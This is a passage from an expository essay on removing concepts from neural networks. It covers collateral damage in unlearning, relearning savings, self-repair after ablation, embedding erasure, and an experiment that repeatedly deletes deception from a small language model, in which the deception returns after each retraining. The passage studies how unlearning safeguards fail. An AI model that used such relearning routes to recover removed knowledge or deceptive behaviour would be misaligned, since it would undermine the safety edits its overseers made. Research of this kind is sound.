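| Llama 3.1, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |

In every row, scores fell more on similar subjects than on general knowledge. ELM hardly lowered Llama 3.1's MMLU score, but it lowered the model's score on similar subjects by 29 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because guessing can earn marks on multiple-choice questions but helps little with open ones. Llama 2 could have kept 53 per cent of its MMLU score by guessing every answer. But guessing can't explain why ELM lowered Gemma 2's scores on the same similar subjects so much more than PISCES did. PISCES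 was clearly more specific than ELM, though in Llama 3.1 its lead over RMU was well within the margin of error.

PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium. This suggests that the damage depends on how a particular network stores a concept, but golf and uranium differ in many other ways.

### Six models, one encyclopedia

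A test of whether shared storage causes collateral damage would ideally remove the same knowledge from networks that differ only in how much storage is shared. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. They chose biology, about 3.7 per cent of the text, as the knowledge to remove, and medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent subjects in which to measure the damage.

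To keep biology apart from the rest to different degrees, they used Selective Gradient Masking. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, consisting of one attention head out of 32 and 64 other units out of 4,096. What happened during training then depended on the article:

| Article | What the model does while reading | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Uses everything | Only the biology part |
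| A random 10% of other articles | Switches off the biology part | Only the rest |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Uses everything | Everything |

The biology part learns most of the biology, and the rest of the network learns to work without that part. The first model trained normally throughout. The others trained this way for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training, and normally before that. The technique's inventors used it to delete knowledge by removing the reserved part after training. Wybitul and colleagues left that part in place because they only wanted models with different amounts of entanglement.

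To measure entanglement, they took 1,024 passages from each of two subject areas and averaged the activity of the model's last layer over each passage. Each passage became a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and each area became a cloud of points. They compared the clouds on three measures: the spread within each cloud relative to the distance between them, the difference between the two distributions, and roughly how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other. Biology moved further from the other subjects on all three measures as the masked share of training grew. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

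The researchers then removed biology from every model by three methods. The first trains the model to predict biology text badly and text on unrelated subjects well. The second trains only on the unrelated subjects while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third is RMU. None of the three trained on the adjacent subjects. The researchers repeated each setting five times and recorded how much each model's prediction error on each kind of text rose from before the removal. They compared the models when the error on biology had risen by 0.4. If they used the usual natural-log units, the model was then giving the correct next word about two-thirds of its original probability.

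At that point, both the first method and RMU did about four times as much damage to unrelated subjects in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. The second method did only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. For adjacent subjects, the first method again gave a fourfold difference, but the damage from RMU did not clearly increase with entanglement, perhaps because RMU damaged those subjects so little.

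Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method. If removing biology from a model does more damage than removing chess, biology may be more entangled, but there is also more of it, and its articles may be harder to predict. Wybitul and colleagues used the same articles and unlearning methods for all six models, so the differences in damage must come from the models themselves.

It is a little less certain that this something was entanglement. The researchers acknowledge that the masking may have changed other properties of the models. For example, the technique gathers biology into a small part of the network, which might make biology easier to remove even if the overlap stayed the same. There was also only one model at each level of masking, so an accident in a model's training would affect the results of all three methods. Even so, this is much better evidence than a correlation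 across concepts.

### Horses, donkeys and zebras

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods for removing single concepts instead of a whole subject. It used Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in 50 steps, guided by a written prompt. Some of the methods change the weights, and some intervene while the picture forms.

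To estimate how entangled a concept is, they recorded activity in the middle of the network, halfway through the 50 steps, for 50 prompts about each concept. They chose neighbours whose average activity was close to the target's. For "horse", these were pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra and mule. A horse prompt counts as overlapping if its activity is as close to that of some neighbour prompt as two horse prompts typically are to each other. The entanglement score is the share of prompts that overlap.

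The researchers then removed the target and generated pictures of its neighbours. A classifier gave each picture one of 65 labels. For each neighbour, the researchers divided the share of correctly labelled pictures after the removal by the share before it. The preservation score is the average of these ratios, expressed as a percentage. A score of 100 means that, on average, the classifier recognised the neighbours as often as before, but the score doesn't measure other changes in the pictures.

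STEREO changes a network's weights to stop a removed concept from returning through indirect prompts. ESD, an older method, changes the weights more gently.

| Concept removed | Entanglement | Neighbours, STEREO | Unrelated things, STEREO | Neighbours, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 96 | 83.03 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 90 | 87.35 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 27 | 81.12 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 77 | 58.02 |
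| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 64 | 93.51 |

STEREO's scores fall steadily as entanglement rises. After it removed dogs, the classifier recognised neighbouring concepts less than 2 per cent as often as before. Removing horses badly damaged the concepts of donkeys and zebras, but it did nearly as much damage to unrelated concepts such as cactuses and jellyfish.

ESD's scores have no such pattern, and its highest score is for dogs. ESD also removed less. A quarter of direct requests for a dog still produced one, and prompts about jockeys still produced horses. Averaged over the five targets, none of the thirteen methods removed the target in more than 90 per cent of direct requests while keeping a preservation score above 80.

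Wang and colleagues later added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between entanglement and STEREO's preservation score is about −0.81, so the trend doesn't depend on castles alone. For the five new targets, the average score over four methods fell only from 65.0 for snakes to 58.8 for cars. The researchers treat the correlations for individual methods as descriptive.

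### What the theorem limits

Wang and colleagues also claim to have proved that no method can escape this trade-off. They observed the fall from 31.96 to 1.81 in one method's results, and the theorem concerns something else. It says that

*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*)/*L*

Here *κ* is the target's entanglement, and *ε* is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. *L* is the most this probability can change per unit of change in the network's activity. On the left, *γ* is a limit on how far, on average, the removal moves the activity for prompts about other things.

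If a prompt that always produced a dog may now do so with probability at most *ε*, its activity must have moved by at least (1 − *ε*)/*L*. Prompts about other things whose activity lies in the same region must move at least as far. If a fraction *κ* of prompts about other things lie in that region, the average movement across all such prompts is at least *κ*(1 − *ε*)/*L*. The researchers estimated *L* at 0.174. With *κ* at 0.89 and *ε* at 0.05, dog prompts would have to move by at least about 5.5 units, and other prompts by at least about 4.9 on average.

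*L* sets a maximum on how much the pictures can change when the activity moves, but no minimum, so the activity for a wolf prompt might move a long way and still produce a good picture of a wolf. The theorem therefore does not imply that any picture of a labrador or a wolf will fail.

One step in the proof also needs an assumption that looks wrong. *κ* measures how much of dogs' region other concepts share. The proof assumes that at least the same fraction of all prompts about other things fall in that region, which for dogs would be 89 per cent. But the five neighbours of "dog" make up only 8 per cent of the other 64 concepts in the classifier's list, and prompts about teapots and volcanoes presumably fall well outside the region. A similar limit might hold for close neighbours alone, with a different number in place of *κ*. The argument does show that if any other prompt shares the region,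 a perfect removal must move its activity at least a little, but this is far weaker than a law about how many pictures a removal must spoil.

### The cavalry problem

The five neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A generator that can still draw a labrador has not lost the ability to draw dogs, so a preservation score near 100 would show that the removal had failed. The classifier hides this because it can give each picture only one label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog.

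The same difficulty affects the other targets to different degrees. None of castle's six neighbours is clearly a kind of castle. Of cat's five, only the kitten is a cat in the everyday sense. Four of horse's seven neighbours are horses, four of bear's five are bears, and all of dog's are dogs. Ranked by this proportion, the five targets fall in the same order as they do by entanglement and by STEREO's scores. Some of the apparent growth in collateral damage is therefore the intended removal of the target. The added targets suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. Nearly all of their neighbours are kinds of the target, yet STEREO still scored 25.1 for snakes, which have an entanglement of 0.37, and 16.0 for cars, which have an entanglement of 0.83.

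The problem is subtler in language models. Suppose we remove HORSE from a model and then ask it ten questions about cavalry. The model should still know that Napoleon had cavalry, but not what animal they rode. If three of the ten questions depend on knowing about horses, a perfect removal would score 7. A tester who expected 10 would report that the removal had damaged a neighbouring concept, and might prefer a worse method that failed to remove HORSE.

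A tester who removes HORSE from a model can't decide which losses count as damage without taking a side on where concepts get their meaning. The tester could mark beforehand the questions that nobody could answer without HORSE, but the philosophers would mark them differently. If CAVALRY means "soldiers who fight on horseback", it contains HORSE, so the model should lose CAVALRY too. Fodor would say that CAVALRY is probably a symbol without parts, so the model should keep it and lose only some beliefs about what cavalry ride.

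An experimenter could avoid some of this by training a comparison model on the same text with everything about horses taken out, then asking both models the same questions about cavalry. If the removal was clean, the two models should fail in roughly the same places. Wybitul and colleagues had a model trained without biology, but they used it only to decide when the unlearning had gone far enough. Filtering has its own faults, since removing every article on horses would also remove facts about farming and war that have little to do with horses.

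Comparing the six models also helps estimate how much of the damage to medicine was avoidable. Some of it was unavoidable, because predicting an article about antibiotics well requires knowing something about bacteria. The adjacent articles were the same for every model. If the unavoidable loss was also about the same, it was no larger than the total loss in the least entangled models. With the first method, the most entangled model lost about four times as much as those models, so on that assumption at least three-quarters of its loss was avoidable.

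By this standard, *The Lord of the Rings* is a fair test of whether Harry Potter has been removed without damaging other knowledge. A person can say who carried the ring without knowing about Hogwarts, so when ELM cut Gemma 2's score on similar subjects by nearly half, most of that loss was probably real collateral damage.

### Shared storage and shared meaning

These experiments support part of what a graded holist predicts. Removing a concept usually harms similar concepts more than distant ones, and the harm tends to grow with the amount of structure they share. But an atomist can accept these results. If Anna burns a recipe that has the vet's telephone number on the back, she loses the number too, although it has nothing to do with food. Similarly, a network may use the same weights for horses and donkeys, and lose both when an edit changes those weights, even if neither concept gets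 any of its meaning from the other.

Overlap also varies in ways that meaning presumably doesn't. Wang and colleagues estimated the entanglement of "castle" at 0.27 in one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in a newer one. Within the older version, it was 0.77 at the tenth step and 0.27 at the twenty-fifth. It would be odd if the meaning of "castle" depended heavily on "fortress" at the tenth step and much less at the twenty-fifth. The six language models learned the same connections between biology and medicine from the same encyclopedia, yet the damage from removing biology differed fourfold.

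A holist could answer that the masking changed the connections inside each model, and with them the meanings. This answer would be ad hoc unless she could show that the least entangled model already used words such as "infection" differently from the others before the removal. She could also point out that concepts may depend on each other without being stored in the same weights. Even if JOCKEY had its own weights and removing HORSE left them untouched, the model would no longer represent a jockey as someone who rides horses, only as a small person in bright clothes who wins races.

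The tests so far mostly record failures, such as the generator no longer being able to draw a donkey, and a failure doesn't show whether the concept has changed or become unusable. A better experiment would use masking during training to store HORSE and DONKEY separately, remove HORSE, and ask the model many questions about donkeys. An atomist would expect wrong answers only to questions that involved horses. A holist would also expect small shifts elsewhere, perhaps in what the model took to be a typical donkey. The experimenter would also have to remove something unrelated from an identical model for comparison, because any change to the weights may shift the answers a little.

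## Whether a removed concept comes back

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, proposed in *Truly Part Of You* (2007) testing knowledge by asking whether a person could rebuild it after it was deleted. He writes that deleting more makes the test stricter. If he lost only the proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, he thinks he could prove it again. If he lost the theorem too, he might never notice there was anything to find, so he would need a hint that the longest side of a right triangle can be calculated.

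Suppose Anna has lost Pythagoras's theorem but still knows about areas. She wants the longest side of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4, and someone gives her a hint. She can fit four copies of the triangle into the corners of a square with sides of 3 + 4 = 7. This leaves a tilted square in the middle, whose sides are the longest sides of the triangles. The large square has an area of 49 and each triangle has an area of 6, so the tilted square has an area of 49 − 24 = 25 and a side of 5. For short sides *a* and *b*, the same steps show that the tilted square has an area of (*a* + *b*)² − 2*ab* = *a*² + *b*². Anna has the theorem again, although no trace of it was left in her mind.

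She could not recover a memorised fact this way. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so. If they lost the belief, they could get it back only by asking a physicist again. One of his readers complains that foreign languages have a similar problem, since knowing about desks doesn't help anyone work out the Spanish word for one. A gun that removed the Spanish word might therefore have a more lasting effect than one that removed the concept of a desk.

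The more closely DOG is tied to its neighbours, the more they may help to rebuild it. If a surgeon removes DOG but spares WOLF, PET and BARK, Anna keeps much of what she needs to form DOG again. Destroying them too may make the removal more lasting, but she then loses those concepts as well. The neighbours can help only if they hold some of the same information as DOG. Another reader says that he memorises as little as possible and derives the rest, so random deletions would soon leave him unable to recover what he had lost.

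### Relearning and savings

A removed concept can seem to come back in three ways. Other parts of Anna's brain might take over the lost part's work at once, so that she never fails a test. She might fail at first but relearn DOG quickly because some trace of it survived. Or she might have no trace left and rederive the concept from what she still knows. Relearning and rederiving are easy to confuse, because in both cases Anna fails on Friday and passes on Monday. Even Anna may not be able to tell which happened. A third reader of Yudkowsky's essay describes rederiving the solution to quadratic equations for a daughter, but could not say how much faint memories had helped.

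The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to measure such traces. In experiments on himself that he published in 1885, he learned lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and learned them again. He often needed less time on the second occasion, even for lists he could no longer recite. He called the difference savings, which we can write as a share of the original time:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

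If a list took him 20 minutes at first and 12 minutes later, the savings were 40 per cent.

This comparison would mislead anyone testing Anna. She first learned DOG as a small child who knew almost nothing else. An adult who knew about wolves and pets but had never heard of dogs could learn a good deal from one sentence about tame wolves that live in people's houses. If a single hint restores DOG, that may show only how much its neighbours can supply. The proper comparison is with an imaginary twin who has all Anna's other concepts but has never had DOG. Suppose Anna needed 200 lessons as a child and her twin needs 10 now:

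| Anna after the shot | Lessons she needs | Savings against her childhood | Savings against her twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of DOG left | 10 | 95% | 0% |
| Some trace left | 4 | 98% | 60% |

Engineers can check whether a network has lost a concept by comparing it with one trained without the relevant material, a comparison nobody can make for a person. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned something with generators retrained without it. Both kinds received 50 training updates on the missing material. Every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one on photographs of celebrities, so traces had survived, but every unlearned model recovered less on handwritten digits. The digit result doesn't show perfect removal either, because a network with no trace of a digit should relearn it about as fast as one that never learned it. Perhaps the unlearning had left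 the weights in a state that made the digit harder to relearn.

Savings in relearning can also be small. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) measured them for facts that a language model had learned earlier. The model typically needed about four training steps to learn a new fact. Earlier learning saved about 0.69 of a step, or 18 per cent, and in one run the margin of error for this percentage included zero. *Lost but not erased* (2026) measured how fast speech models relearned their first language after switching to another, as children adopted abroad do. The researchers then exchanged layers between models to find which layers gave the "adoptee" model its advantage.

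Quick recovery may have little to do with the concept itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models recovered more after training on sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones than after training on sentences about the same topic. The unlearning may have partly suppressed a way of answering, which the retraining then restored. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes removing such remnants by training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new network can reproduce the old one's answers without starting from the weights in which traces might survive.

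### When other parts take over

*The Hydra Effect* gave immediate takeover its best-known name in 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied a language model with seven billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Some later units that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

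This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random and so teaches a network to cope without them. Dropout therefore cannot explain the result. The researchers suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout, though they call this conjecture.

Some of the repair happens because language models rescale their running total before they produce a word, so removing one contribution can make the remaining ones count for more. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this rescaling can make up for around 30 per cent of an attention head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

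Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the rest isn't takeover either. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, *λ*, from 1 in the intact model to 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. They found that the contribution of a typical later unit followed a straight line:

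*E* = *own* + *γλ*

Here *own* is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. Take an imaginary unit with an *own* value of 1 and a *γ* of −3:

| Strength of the main signal | Unit's contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | 4 |

This unit followed the same rule throughout, though someone who compared only the intact and damaged networks might call it a backup, because it changed from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the main signal fell below some level. Of the 81 later units the signal could reach, 52 opposed it as this unit did and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted those at two strengths in between fairly well. This is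 good evidence against a hidden switch, though it comes from a single task and a single word of output.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how repair varies with model size. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers silenced enough of the attention heads that retrieve the name to reduce the advantage of "Mary" over "John" by 0.5 points. In a model with 410 million weights, the rest of the network made up slightly more than the loss. In one with 12 billion, about 0.38 points stayed lost.

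Part of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the answer. They reduced its advantage by about 1.1 points in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to remove. Other heads also compensated, since the damage increased in every model when Gupta and colleagues stopped selected ones from adjusting. The experiment used one kind of sentence, so it doesn't show that large models are generally worse at repairing themselves.

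To remove a concept, one must also find the parts that will take over, which is difficult in practice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding eight known backup heads, which take over when the main heads are removed, in GPT-2 small, an older language model. Ranking heads by the damage caused by removing each from the intact network placed a backup head above an ordinary one only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Removing the main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance had grown, raised the figure to 94 per cent. Someone removing a concept would therefore have to remove the obvious parts, look again, and remove whatever had become important.

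This compensation happens while a network processes a single prompt, without any change to its weights. If Anna's brain compensated as quickly, she would never have lost DOG, so the removal would have failed the test of efficacy and the question of durability would not arise. But these experiments measure the score the network gives to a word such as "Mary" or "true", and a network may still produce a word without having kept the whole concept.

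### Erasing the embeddings too

A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Methods such as RMU change only later layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that the embeddings of tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "wand" still held enough information about Harry Potter to help a model relearn the concept. Their method, EMBER, finds features that the embeddings of related tokens share and subtracts them. In Llama 3.1 it changed at most 174 embeddings for any concept, or about 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary. Engineers can combine it with methods that change later layers.

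The researchers removed 18 concepts, one at a time. They then trained each edited model on paragraphs that discussed the missing concept but left out the answers to the test questions. The intact Llama model answered 84.4 per cent of these multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Method | Correct after removal | Correct after relearning |
|---|---|---|
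| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

CRISP trains a model to suppress features associated with the concept, while SNMF edits the weights of later layers directly. Before relearning, RMU alone looked as thorough as any other method, since the model did no better than guessing. After relearning, the model had about three-quarters of its original advantage over guessing. With SNMF and EMBER, the model scored 35 per cent after relearning, having regained only about 6 points, which left it with about a sixth of its original advantage. EMBER helped less in a second model, Gemma 2, where it reduced the score after relearning from 56 to 47 per cent for RMU and from 55 to 42 per cent for CRISP.

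Since the paragraphs left out the answers, the models presumably recovered many of them from traces of the removed knowledge. But a paragraph about Quidditch might also help a model rule out an implausible option. To separate these two effects, a tester would need the score of a model that had never learned about Harry Potter but had read the same paragraphs.

Editing embeddings also raises the old question of whether the concept has gone or only the word. Suslik and colleagues edited English tokens, and they expect the concept to remain accessible in other languages. If so, part of the effect resembles anomia. The effect goes beyond losing a word, though, because one edited model could still describe Prince Harry but did not recognise Harry Potter. The edits could also damage related concepts. After the researchers removed Valentine's Day from Llama, it described the scent of a rose sensibly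 but repeated itself in a loop when they asked for a romantic film.

### Ten rounds of removing deception

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) repeatedly removed the concept of deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small language model with 82 million weights, to see whether the concept would eventually stop coming back. Kapelko defined deception as giving a false answer when a prompt called for one, and had GPT-4 write 1,000 true statements and 1,000 deceptive ones. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko identified the features most associated with the deceptive statements, deleted up to 50 of them, and then trained the model on the deceptive statements for five rounds.

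In Kapelko's experiment, the model's deception score fell after every deletion and recovered during every retraining, with no lasting decline over the ten cycles. The model also became worse at predicting language, as its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its other abilities.

The experiment supports this only weakly. Training a model on a thousand deceptive statements may teach it to deceive whether or not anything survived the deletion. Only a comparison with a model that had never learned to deceive could show whether this one relearned faster because something survived. Perplexity rose mostly during the retraining, which might have harmed the model's language even without the deletion. Kapelko acknowledges that he also didn't try deleting random features.

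The score is doubtful. It divides a feature's highest activity on the deceptive statements by its average activity on the true ones. Even a feature unrelated to deception would usually get a high score, because the highest of many values is normally well above their average. The score is also limited to activity inside the network, and a feature could become active again without the model giving more false answers.

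### Withholding the concept of consciousness

If a network has never had a concept, it has no traces to relearn from and must derive the concept from other things. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for machine consciousness based on this idea. They think people find it easy to imagine swapping bodies or surviving their own death because people know firsthand what experience is like. Since a machine could repeat what it had read about such things, they would keep it from learning about consciousness, then question it to see how readily it grasped these ideas. In the most demanding version, the machine would have to come up with such a concept without prompting.

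Engineers would have to leave the material out of training from the start, because if they deleted the concept from a finished model, its quick return might come from leftover traces. How much to leave out is unclear. If they removed only discussions of consciousness, the machine would still read novels full of pain, dreams and ghosts, and might reconstruct the concept from those. If they also removed the novels and words such as "feel" and "seem", it might be unable to understand the questions or express an answer.

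A machine could also arrive at something like the concept without any experience. A robot whose camera sometimes fails, for example, could usefully distinguish how things look to it from how they are. David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that Schneider and Turner's test would not convince the people who most need it. Someone who doubts that a certain kind of machine could be conscious, however well it talks, has the same reason to doubt one that passes. Failing would also prove little, since babies and dogs would fail, and Schneider and Turner accept that a conscious being might not pass.

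Nobody seems to have published a full version of the test. Researchers have trained language models without biology, a topic whose articles they can find and remove from an encyclopedia. It would be harder to remove what people say about their feelings and how things seem to them, because they mention these in writing about almost anything.
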